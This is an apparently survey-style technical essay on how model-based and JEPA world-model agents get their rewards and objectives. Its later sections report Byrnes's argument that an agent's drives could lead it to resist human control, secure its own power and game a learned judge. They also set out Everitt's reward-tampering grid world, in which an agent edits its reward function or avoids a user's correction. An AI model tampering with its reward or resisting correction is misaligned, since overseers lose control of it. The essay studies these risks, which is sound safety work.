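The slides call guardrails "objectives", "costs" and "constraints", but a cost and a constraint can lead to different plans. Suppose a safe plan has a task cost of 2.0 and no guardrail cost, while a dangerous one has a task cost of 0.5 and a guardrail cost of 1.0. An agent that adds the costs chooses the dangerous plan, because its total is 1.5 rather than 2.0. The first reward for YouTube's compression agent had the same weakness. A constraint would exclude the dangerous plan however well it did at the task. But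 even a strict guardrail applies only to predicted states, so it can't exclude a plan whose danger the world model fails to predict.

LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which an agent plans, acts briefly and plans again. He would keep reinforcement learning for adjusting the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome. The critic from his 2022 proposal therefore remains, and the task and guardrail objectives serve the function of the intrinsic cost.

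According to the slides, AMI Labs' agents plan this way, can accomplish new tasks without prior training, and are "controllable and safe". The planning results in the slides come from three research systems: DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel. These results are good evidence that planning with a separate objective works on short tasks, but they are not evidence about guardrails, because all three systems plan with a task cost alone.

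### Planning towards a picture

The last two are JEPAs (joint embedding predictive architectures), which LeCun also set out in 2022. A JEPA encodes an observation as a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state without reproducing the image. It can therefore leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the movement of leaves.

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to an existing image encoder. They froze DINOv2, a public encoder trained on a large collection of images, and trained a predictor on recorded actions and images, without rewards. They wanted a world model that works for any task in its environment, and objected that predicting reward, as Dreamer and TD-MPC2 do, makes a model "task-specific".

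To give DINO-WM a task, someone supplies an image of the desired result. The cost of a plan is

‖ẑ − z_g‖²,

where ẑ is the predicted latent state after the last action and z_g is the encoded goal image. The formula subtracts one list of numbers from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. On their hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 45% over earlier world models in reaching goals. The six test environments included mazes, a T-shaped block to push into position and loose particles to gather into a square.

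DINO-WM also trained a decoder, but only so that people could look at the predictions. Training the predictor on the decoder's errors made planning worse. Unlike Dreamer 1 to 3, DINO-WM doesn't need to learn from image reconstruction errors, because it starts with an encoder that already represents images well.

V-JEPA 2-AC applied this method to physical robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with a billion weights on over a million hours of internet video, then froze it. They then trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings included failures, and the training used no labels for task, success or reward.

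The cost is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares. Each encoded image has 360,448 numbers. In the main timing test, the arm chose each movement as follows:

1. The encoder converts the current camera image and the goal image into latent states.
2. The planner samples 800 possible movements, each limited to about 13 centimetres.
3. The predictor estimates the latent state after each movement.
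4. The planner computes each one's distance from the goal and samples new movements close to the best.
5. After ten rounds, the arm carries out the resulting movement, takes a new image and starts again.

This took 16 seconds per movement. Assran and colleagues limited the size of the movements because large ones were rare in the training data, so the predictor would be less reliable for them. The limit serves a similar purpose to the penalties that keep DiWA's policy near its demonstrations.

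They also mapped the cost for one task in which the correct movement was 0.1 units in one direction. The lowest cost was at about 0.05 units, so the arm would move in the right direction but only about half as far as it should. Replanning after every movement corrects such errors.

The table gives success rates on robots in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Each task had 20 trials. Octo is a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

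| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Picking up and placing an object went better than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp. The different goal images or the small number of trials may explain this.

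For the last two tasks, people also supplied two intermediate images, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner used the first as its goal for four steps, the second for the next ten and the final image for the last four. In LeCun's design, the system would produce such subgoals itself at a higher level of planning, or its critic would account for outcomes beyond the planning horizon. Assran and colleagues note that picking and placing without intermediate images would require longer plans, in which prediction errors accumulate. They also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

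### A fixed formula and a learned distance

Training doesn't change the formula for distance, but the encoder determines which situations are close together. Suppose an encoder produces only two numbers, the positions of a cup and of the robot's arm. In the goal image, the cup is at 5 and the arm is at 0. A second encoder produces the same number for the cup but halves the number for the arm.

| Plan | Cup ends at | Arm ends at | Squared distance, first encoder | Squared distance, second encoder |
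|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cup to its place | 5 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Leave the cup short, return the arm | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With the first encoder, the planner leaves the cup in the wrong place because the arm then matches the goal image better. With the second, it moves the cup to 5, even though the formula and the goal image are the same. The person who supplies the image may not care where the arm ends up, but the encoder gives the arm in the image some weight.

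DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC at least keep their encoders frozen. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and the predictor together from scratch, which risks collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same vector. The prediction error would then be zero, because the next vector would always be the same. Every plan would also have a distance of zero from every goal, so the planner would score every plan as a complete success.

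LeWorldModel prevents this with a second loss:

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the prediction error. The second, SIGReg, measures how far the distribution of the latent states Z departs from a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. If the encoder collapsed, its latent states would have no spread. The weight λ is 0.1, and neither term involves a reward.

| | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel |
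|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder during the predictor's training | Frozen | Frozen | Learns |
| Fixed formula | Squared distance | L1 distance | Squared distance |
| Reward predictor | None | None | None |
| Critic | None | None | None |

LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and plans up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. On the block-pushing task, it beat DINO-WM, and its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, an earlier JEPA planner that also learns its encoder. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm. On the simplest task, going through a door from one room to another, LeWorldModel did worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forced the latent states of a very simple environment to spread out in too many directions. If so, a training term unrelated to any task distorted the planner's objective.

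*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) also trains the latent states to match measured positions and motion. It outperformed LeWorldModel on three tasks, with success rates of 100% on the two-room task, 98% on block pushing and 87% on the cube, and roughly matched it on a fourth. Adding the measurements improved planning on all four tasks. The measurements give the latent state a physical meaning without involving a reward, but the physical state must be measurable during training.

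Other planners keep the same kind of objective. *UniJEPA* (2026) freezes its encoder and adds up the squared distance to the goal at every step of the plan, which favours plans that get close early. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales the predictor to 8 billion weights and still searches for the actions that bring the predicted latent state closest to a goal image.

### Making distance track value

Closeness in latent space can be a poor measure of progress. A goal just behind a wall may look close even if the only way to reach it is through a distant door. A planner that minimises distance over a few steps will press the agent against the wall.

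Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, with LeCun among them, trained the encoder E to remove this problem. They define the value of a state s for a goal g as

V(s, g) = −‖E(s) − E(g)‖,

and train it to match the value of a simple task, in which each step away from the goal costs 1. If the route through the door takes 30 steps and the discount γ is 0.99, the two sides of the wall should be about 26 apart, however similar they look.

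For each recorded step from s to s′, the training error is

x = −1 + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g),

with 0 in place of −1 if s is already the goal. The loss squares x but gives positive errors more weight than negative ones. A positive error means that the step went better than the current estimate, so the estimates move towards the best behaviour in the recordings. This matters because the recordings contain random movements.

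The table shows the share of plans that succeeded. The two wall columns use recordings with small and large movements. A quasi-distance from A to B can differ from the one from B to A.

| How the encoder learns | Wall, small movements | Wall, large movements | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with a term against collapse | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value, ordinary distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, quasi-distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
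| Value with quasi-distance, plus prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The quasi-distance version did best in every test. Its encoder was trained first, on the value loss alone, and its predictor afterwards. Destrade and colleagues expect encoders trained on prediction to be more general and to cope better with randomness, which is a known source of bias in their own method.

Training the encoder this way weakens the separation between objective and model. In V-JEPA 2-AC, no error in predicting reward or value reaches the encoder, whereas in the value-trained version such errors determine the entire latent state that the predictor uses. The distance also becomes a critic, because it estimates the total remaining cost of reaching the goal.

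This planner keeps reward more external than MuZero, whose model is trained on one game's score. Its value loss covers many goals, so people can change the goal image without retraining. But the learned distance counts only steps, so making the agent save energy or avoid a wet floor on the way would require a different distance, and therefore a different encoder.

### The cost and the critic have not come together

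No published system appears to combine a learned JEPA world model with LeCun's intrinsic cost and a separate critic that predicts it. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel have neither the intrinsic cost nor the critic. The goal image gives them a temporary objective for one task, and they have no permanent drives or constraints. Destrade and colleagues' method has a critic, but no separate intrinsic cost for it to predict beyond a fixed cost of 1 per step. *VJEPA* (2026) lists their method among several extensions of JEPA planning, which otherwise mostly minimises a goal-based cost.

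Existing systems already have parts of this design. AlphaZero combines a fixed rule with a learned value but has no learned world model, and PETS has a hand-written reward but no critic. Destrade and colleagues note that control engineers have added learned value functions to model-predictive control. Combining a fixed cost with a learned one is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Writing an intrinsic cost for a general-purpose agent in terms of a learned latent state looks much harder.

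### Byrnes's objection: nobody knows what to write

Steven Byrnes makes that case in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to powerful AI, and asks exactly what code should go into the intrinsic cost.

Some of LeCun's suggested drives could work against human control. An agent that minimises the cost of a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to gain control over its situation. Deleting these drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and even an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve with more power and resources.

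The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his proposal, people watch video from the robot and rate, for instance, whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. This makes the module immutable, but it still contains a learned evaluator like the ones in DiWA and WMPO.

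Byrnes expects this to fail because both the judge and the critic that predicts its scores can be wrong about situations unlike their training examples. Planning makes both problems worse because it steers the agent toward such errors. An agent might discover that videos of happy people get a good score from the judge, then edit the videos until some strange texture gets an even better one. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching the videos off.

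LeCun argues that written objectives are much simpler to engineer than complete behaviours, and more robust, because the agent can adapt when conditions change. That is true of a legged robot that should stand up. Byrnes worries about what a very capable agent would do if it adapted to pursue a slightly wrong objective. LeCun does not seem to have replied to the essay directly, and the 2026 slides do not specify what the guardrails would contain or who would write them.

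In the comments, one reader proposed a model trained on text and video to predict how a typical human would feel. Byrnes replied that a video predictor can only predict video. Another reader suggested training a small classifier on the predictor's internal features, which Byrnes called the original proposal with a better starting point. DiWA partly supports both the second reader and Byrnes, since a world model's features made its classifiers more precise, but the classifiers still needed labelled examples.

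Learned scoring functions do give good scores to bad results in small systems, as the blurred robot videos showed. Experiments with these planners can't test whether a flawed objective would lead an agent to resist control. Byrnes's question doesn't arise when a robot arm is given a goal image, because the image describes one small task and a person can replace it.

### An immutable cost that reads changing states

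Another reader of the essay pointed out that the intrinsic cost would take latent states as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this raises a new problem, because the latent states change as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay the same.

Suppose the second number in the latent state is the battery's charge, from 0 to 1, and the intrinsic cost is 1 minus that number, so the cost is 0 when the battery is full and 1 when it is empty. After more training, the same number might represent the charge already used. The same cost function would then give a full battery a cost of 1 and an empty one a cost of 0, so the agent would try to run its battery down.

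Training like LeWorldModel's does not prevent such a change. Rotating the whole latent space, together with the predictions, changes neither the prediction error nor the match to a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, so the training does not determine what each latent number represents.

A goal image largely avoids this problem. The encoder can process the image again after any further training, and rotating both latent states leaves the distance between them unchanged. Training can't silently swap a full battery for an empty one, but it can still stretch the space, as in the example with the cup and the arm, so the cost isn't fully stable.

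One commenter answered Byrnes that "immutable" could mean learning very slowly. The world model's high-level states would also have to change slowly, perhaps barely at all over five years, so that people and the surrounding safety systems could keep up. The commenter also recalled a proposal to train separate networks to translate latent states into text. The answer is coherent, but it gives up strict immutability, and an agent that can hardly revise its high-level concepts may be slow to understand anything new.

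Freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do, is simpler and has a similar drawback. Another option is to apply a written cost to decoded physical quantities, as Chandra and colleagues did in simulation. Maes and colleagues found that a small network could read a block's location from LeWorldModel's latent state with a correlation of 0.999, and its angle with a correlation of 0.990. A written cost could use the decoded location and angle, but engineers would have to retrain the decoder whenever the latent representation changed.

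### The five questions for V-JEPA 2-AC

| Question | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People choose the distance formula and the goal image; a learned encoder determines what counts as close |
| What scores imagined steps? | The fixed formula, applied to learned latent states |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | No, since it predicts no rewards or values |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | Yes, for a goal that an image can show |
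| Does the reward stay fixed? | Yes, for a given goal image, because the encoder is frozen |

The fourth answer is an advantage over the robot agents that use learned classifiers to judge success. Someone who wanted a drawer left half open could photograph it in that position and start planning without training a new classifier, though the arm might not succeed.

An image can't express every goal. It can show a full glass on a table, but not that the robot should carry it without spilling, or that any place on the table will do. Assran and colleagues suggest stating goals in language as a next step, which would require another learned network to translate a sentence into something the planner can measure.

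## How often the separation survives, and why it breaks

V-JEPA 2-AC scores its plans with a formula that training can't change, and people can give it a new goal without retraining. Few other systems have either property. The table summarizes the answers for 13 of the systems. Dreamer 1 to 3 share a row because their answers match, and the row for *Dream to Remember* covers its practice in imagination.

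| System | Who writes the reward? | What scores imagined steps? | Do reward errors train the shared model? | Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | Does the reward stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | People | Rules and a learned value | No, the model is the rules | No | All but the value |
| PETS | People | Written function | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doom agent | People | Written count of predicted survival | Partly | No | Yes |
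| MuZero on Atari | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
| EfficientZero | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
| TD-MPC2 | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
| MuZero-RC | People | Learned value | Value errors do | No | Only the written rule |
| Dreamer 1 to 3 | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
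| MuDreamer | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
| EPM | People | Learned predictions | Yes | No | Only the written rule |
| Dreamer 4 | People | Learned predictions | In one of three phases | Only among 20 tasks | All but the value, in phase 3 |
| *Dream to Remember* | A classifier | Learned predictions | No | No | All but the value |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | People | Written formula on learned features | No | Yes, if an image can show the goal | Yes |

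People wrote the reward for 12 of the 13 systems. Only PETS and V-JEPA 2-AC use fixed code for all the scoring of imagined steps, and only these two accept a new reward freely. In AlphaZero and the Doom agent, fixed code does part of the scoring and a learned prediction does the rest. The other nine rely on learned scores. Twelve of the systems have a learned world model, and in three of them (PETS, V-JEPA 2-AC and *Dream to Remember*) errors in predicting reward or value do not change that model.

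Reward is therefore nearly always external in the textbook sense, but rarely in the sense the safety proposals require. PETS is the only one of the 13 agents that uses no learned weights to score a predicted state.

The figure of 2 in 13 depends on what counts as a separate system. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel plan with the same kind of formula as V-JEPA 2-AC. The figure would be 4 in 11 if those two had their own rows, EfficientZero and MuZero-RC were merged with MuZero, and MuDreamer and EPM were merged with Dreamer. The systems counted are also well-known designs and their offshoots, not a random sample of the field.

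### What benchmarks, libraries and surveys record

*Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2019) tested 11 model-based algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks and gave all 11 the reward as a formula, so none had to learn it. Ten still had to learn how the robot moves. Supplying the reward was a condition of the benchmark, so it doesn't establish how people used the algorithms elsewhere. The tasks also provided measured states, which a formula can use directly, instead of camera images.

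Talvitie (2018) described similar habits in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, writing that work on learned models commonly ignored the reward or, if the model was for planning, assumed that the reward function was given.

By 2021, researchers may have been moving away from giving agents the reward function. Pineda and colleagues found that the given reward in the original PETS code made comparisons with other methods confusing, so they tested PETS with learned rewards, which they called a "more standard" set-up. Their library supports both, but the user must always supply a written rule for when an episode ends.

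Individual papers can be hard to classify. The theory in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Model-Based Actor-Critic* (2021) assumes a known reward, "but in practice, we learn a reward function". *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes a known reward in its main proofs, then extends them to a reward learned as part of the world model. Classifying by problem statement alone would put both papers in the wrong category, or at least a doubtful one.

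Surveys don't show how often the separation survives either. Moerland and colleagues sort methods by whether they learn the model and whether they learn a value function or policy, not by where the reward comes from. They also reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that learn a value function or policy, which would exclude both V-JEPA 2-AC and PETS, the clearest case of separation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the learned model as an estimate of the reward as well as the transitions.

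No survey appears to count how many agents are given their reward and how many learn to predict it, so there is no reliable percentage for the field, but the evidence supports a rough pattern. Agents were commonly given their reward in research on robots with measured states, at least until about 2019. Agents that learn from images usually predict their reward, unless their objective is the distance to a goal image. People probably write the original reward in most cases, though less often for physical robots, where a learned classifier may replace the hand-written rule.

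Some recent work goes further and predicts only the reward. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) does this for agents that write machine-learning programs. Before a program runs, a model trained on the results of earlier runs predicts the program's reward.

### Four reasons to let a network do the scoring

The most basic reason the separation breaks is that the environment gives no reward for an imagined step, so MuZero's search on Atari uses predicted rewards. Using predicted rewards often does little harm to performance. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) replaced a model-based agent's true reward function with a learned one and found no catastrophic loss of performance.

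A programmer who has the reward function may still be unable to apply it to a latent state like the Doom agent's, because the numbers in that state aren't labelled.

Engineers may also want reward errors to train the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues object to treating representation, model and planning as separate problems, because the agent then can't adapt its representation or model to what planning needs. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a model trained only to predict well may not be the best one for control. MuDreamer's results with moving traffic in the background support this, though DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, did about as well on ordinary backgrounds.

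The last reason is the short planning horizon. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead, so it needs a learned value for everything afterwards. With longer plans, the rewards of individual steps would make up more of the score. But Wang and colleagues found that a longer horizon can lower performance, because there are more action sequences to search and the model's errors add up. Those errors can greatly reduce the score. On the simulated four-legged Ant, a planner with the true dynamics scored 12,115, while PETS, which used the same search method and written reward but learned dynamics, scored 1,166.

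### A perfect rule that fails on imagined pictures

A written reward function can fail even if it can be applied to every imagined state. Talvitie showed this with Shooter, a small video game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, an ordinary hit earns 10 and a bullseye earns 20. The reward function checks the picture for the explosion that follows each kind of hit, and it is correct for every picture the game can produce.

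The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous picture. If the patch is too small, the model can't draw the explosion accurately, so the written reward function doesn't detect it and gives no reward.

Suppose a bullet takes five steps to reach the bullseye. With Talvitie's discount of 0.9, the shot is worth 20 × 0.9⁵ − 1, or about 10.8, in the real game. In the flawed model it is worth −1, so the planner has no reason to fire. Recordings of the real game contain no misshapen explosions, so they can't be used to determine what reward one should get.

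Talvitie's solution is to run the game and the model side by side with the same actions. A reward predictor then learns to give the model's picture z the reward that the game paid in its real state s. The quantity to reduce is

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|,

where R is the true reward and R̂ the predicted one. Talvitie proved that this sum limits the error in the value the model assigns to a sequence of actions, provided the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on the state. The formula has no separate term for errors in the pictures. A misshapen explosion does no harm if the predictor has learned that it means 20 points.

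In the version of Shooter with patches that were too small, the written reward function failed under both of Talvitie's methods for training the world model. Under the stronger method, a reward predictor trained only on real pictures did better than the written function but still poorly. With the side-by-side training, that method performed about as well as planning with a perfect model.

This toy game is only one example, but it shows a second way for a correct reward function to fail. The Doom agent's written reward counted successes that weren't real, whereas this one failed to count some successes. Talvitie's repair gives up the separation, because the predictor learns the mistakes of one particular model and has to be retrained if that model is replaced. EPM's open-loop loss does something similar for Dreamer's reward head.

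Since the pictures don't have to be right, one could train the model itself only to predict rewards. Talvitie saw the result as support for systems that did this, including value prediction networks. Schrittwieser and colleagues call these networks perhaps the closest precursor of MuZero.

### Code that changes the reward first

People may write a reward and then change it in ordinary code before any network receives it. The best-known case is DQN, an early DeepMind agent that learned Atari games without a world model. Its code clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores.

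In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. After reward clipping, each is worth 1, so two pellets count for more than the most valuable ghost. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) compared a clipped agent with one that received the real scores. The clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the agent with real scores learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

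Training on the real reward didn't always give a better result. In Time Pilot, the agent trained on real scores quickly shot the mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and collected more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the discount of 0.99, which limits the agent to rewards within about a dozen seconds.

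Their method, Pop-Art, rescales what the network learns and leaves the objective alone. It keeps a running mean μ and spread σ of the training targets Y and trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, the program adjusts the weights w and b of the last layer:

w_new = (σ / σ_new) w, b_new = (σb + μ − μ_new) / σ_new.

Pop-Art keeps every prediction the same in real points. The agent with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of 57 games.

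Engineers had good reason to clip rewards. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games. Without Pop-Art, the agent's median score was close to 60% of human performance with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped rewards. With Pop-Art, the scores were 110% and 101%. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly compress their targets instead, as MuZero does, which preserves the difference in reward between a pellet and a ghost.

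Clipping leaves reward outside any network, and anyone can read the code that clips it. But someone who inspected only the game's scoring rules would be wrong about what DQN maximised, so an inspection has to cover everything between the reward function and the agent.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Many simulated tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000, even though the robot could have continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls it a common mistake to treat such a stop as a real ending. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, so a state where it can keep running is worth 100. If the program treats the time limit as an ending, the training target for the last step is 1. If it adds the discounted value of the next state, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Treating the limit as an ending sometimes trains the agent to value an ordinary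 running position as nearly worthless. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from adding the next state's value, particularly for Ant and the half-cheetah.

The choice of algorithm can also affect the reward function. Wang and colleagues rewrote some reward functions in their benchmark because two older methods need to calculate how the reward changes with the robot's state.

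### Plan2Explore chooses the reward after exploring

An engineer can keep reward out of a world model by training it before anyone has chosen a task. Dreamer 4 does this with recorded video in its first phase. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) did it earlier with Plan2Explore, an agent that collects its own experience. Plan2Explore uses the first Dreamer's world model but gets no task reward while exploring.

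It looks for situations that its model can't yet predict. Five small networks each predict the features of the next image, and the amount by which they disagree becomes the reward:

D(s, a) = (1/4) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average of all five. A policy practises in imagination to find high disagreement, then acts in the real environment, and the new experience trains the model. Random events don't hold its attention for ever, because with enough data all five networks predict the same average outcome and the disagreement disappears.

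Afterwards, someone supplies a reward function, and a program uses it to label the stored experience with rewards. A reward predictor learns from those labels, and a new policy trains in imagination. Sekar and colleagues compared this agent with a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward from the start.

| Test | Plan2Explore | Dreamer | Share of Dreamer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of the task, average of 20 tasks | 563.58 | 694.77 | 81% |
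| 150,000 steps on the task, average of 8 tasks | 643.73 | 700.27 | 92% |

The loss varied by task. In the first test, Plan2Explore scored 433 to Dreamer's 337 at making a one-legged robot hop, but only 183 to Dreamer's 921 at making a four-legged robot walk.

Plan2Explore did much better than Dreamer when the task changed. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer only on running forwards with the half-cheetah, then used its experience for running backwards and for flips in both directions. Dreamer did about as well as an agent that had explored at random, and Plan2Explore outperformed Dreamer on all three tasks. The cheetah's body was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that a reward can narrow a world model through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

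However, Plan2Explore doesn't make the reward external in the second sense, because the written function scores only stored experience and a learned predictor still scores the imagined steps. Plan2Explore does let the same model serve many tasks, each with its own predictor and policy.

### Forward-backward models take a new reward in seconds

A forward-backward model avoids both imagined rollouts and the reward predictor. It relies on the successor measure, which counts how often an agent will visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. If M(s′ | s, a) is that count for state s′ after action a in state s, then the value of the action is

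Q(s, a) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) r(s′), summed over all states s′.

Suppose the discount is 0.9, so the discounted counts of future steps add up to 10. After a certain action, a humanoid will spend 6 of these steps standing, 3 crouching and 1 lying down. If standing earns 1 point per step, the action is worth 6 points. If crouching earns the point instead, the action is worth 3, and calculating this new value requires no retraining.

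This evaluates one fixed way of behaving, but a new reward usually calls for new behaviour. The model therefore learns a whole family of policies, each identified by a vector z, and two networks, F and B. The product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) approximates how often policy z will visit s′, relative to how common s′ is in the data. To use a new reward, a program does the following:

1. It applies the written function r to a sample of recorded states.
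2. It averages r(s)B(s) over the sample to get z.
3. It runs the policy for that z, which training has already prepared to choose actions with a high value of F(s, a, z) · z.

The written reward function reads only recorded states, whose meanings are known, so there is no need to interpret imagined states. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) calls such agents "behavioral foundation models". They train without reward, then produce a policy for a new reward function without further learning or planning.

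Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, built Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated humanoid whose state is described by 358 numbers. On 45 reward functions, they compared it with TD3, a standard method without a world model, and trained TD3 from scratch for each function. Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's performance, and a larger version with 288 million weights reached 72%.

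It was also fast, taking about 12 seconds to score the recorded states, compute z and run a 300-step episode. A planner that used the true simulator scored 17.8% higher but needed at least 30 minutes per episode. Planning with a learned model did so badly that Tirinzoni and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

Meta Motivo's lower scores may overstate the loss. Fifty people watched clips of both agents and judged that the two agents succeeded at the reward tasks about equally often. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3's in 4%. TD3 apparently got its higher reward by moving in ways that the people who wrote the reward wouldn't have chosen.

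Compressing a reward into z loses information. If B produces the same vector for a controlled crouch and a fall to the knees, no reward function can make the agent prefer one to the other. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the usual way of computing z can reproduce high rewards inaccurately, which leads to worse policies. It proposes a correction that improved average performance with all five kinds of features tested. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the separate difficulty of learning successor measures. It instead trains the features to predict the next latent state, with an extra term to prevent collapse, and gets competitive results.

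| Question | Plan2Explore | Meta Motivo |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reward? | People, after exploration | People, after training |
| What scores imagined steps? | Predicted rewards, then a learned value | Nothing: the written function scores recorded states |
| Do reward errors train the shared model? | No, exploration uses no task reward | No, training uses no task reward |
| Can someone swap the reward without retraining? | No, but practice needs no new experience | Yes, within the limits of z |
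| Does the reward stay fixed? | The rule does, the predictor and value do not | Yes |

Meta Motivo keeps reward nearly as separate as PETS does, but its behaviour doesn't depend on the written reward alone. During training, a second network learns to tell the agent's movements from about 29 hours of human motion capture, and the policies earn a bonus for movements it can't tell apart. This bonus makes the agent look human, but it also limits what a new reward can achieve, since Meta Motivo struggles with movements that are rare in the recordings, such as those on the ground. A reward for crawling can therefore be fully readable and still produce an agent that crawls badly, because the learned preference for movements like those in the recordings isn't in the reward's code.

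## What the record suggests for larger objective-driven agents

Meta Motivo can only move a simulated body, so it can't rewrite the code that computes its reward. An objective-driven agent, which chooses actions by optimising an explicit objective over predicted outcomes, could affect far more if it ran a laboratory or worked on ordinary computers. Some lessons from games and robots should carry over to such an agent, but others probably depended on conditions that would no longer hold, such as the agent having no practical way to interfere with its reward.

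Even games don't guarantee that condition. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could use the bug to set the score directly.

### When an agent can change its own reward function

Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want only diamonds there, but the reward program initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond by mistake. Stepping on one tile flips the value of rocks between +1 and −1, and another tile does the same for diamonds. A user elsewhere on the grid corrects both values if the agent comes by.

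Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and only the final arrangement counts.

| Plan | Ends up in the goal area | Reward the agent would receive | Score by its present reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function alone | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the value of diamonds | Two rocks and a diamond | 3 | 1 |
| Let the user correct both values | One diamond | 1 | −1 |

An agent that plans for the highest future reward signal flips the value of diamonds in its reward function, because this earns it an extra point. If the agent instead judges predicted futures by its present reward function, it leaves the function alone. It gains nothing from the change, because the diamond still subtracts a point and the plan scores 1.

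Everitt and colleagues call the second method current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At time k, the agent maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the predicted state at time t, and Θₖ and Θₜ are the settings of the reward function now and at time t. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for a design in which agents could rewrite any part of their own code.

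An external signal that the agent learns to predict may be less safe than a fixed function inside the agent. The textbook calls reward external because the agent can't change it at will, but that stops being true once an agent can reach the computer that produces the signal. If the agent then tampers once by accident, it will record a high reward, and a predictor like MuZero's will learn to predict high reward from tampering. PETS, by contrast, applies its written function to every predicted state, so a plan to edit some other copy of the function would not score any higher.

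The agent with the fixed function still delivers two rocks and no diamonds. It also avoids the user, because its current function gives a score of −1 to the result of a correction. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. That incentive is useful if the function is right, but dangerous if it is wrong.

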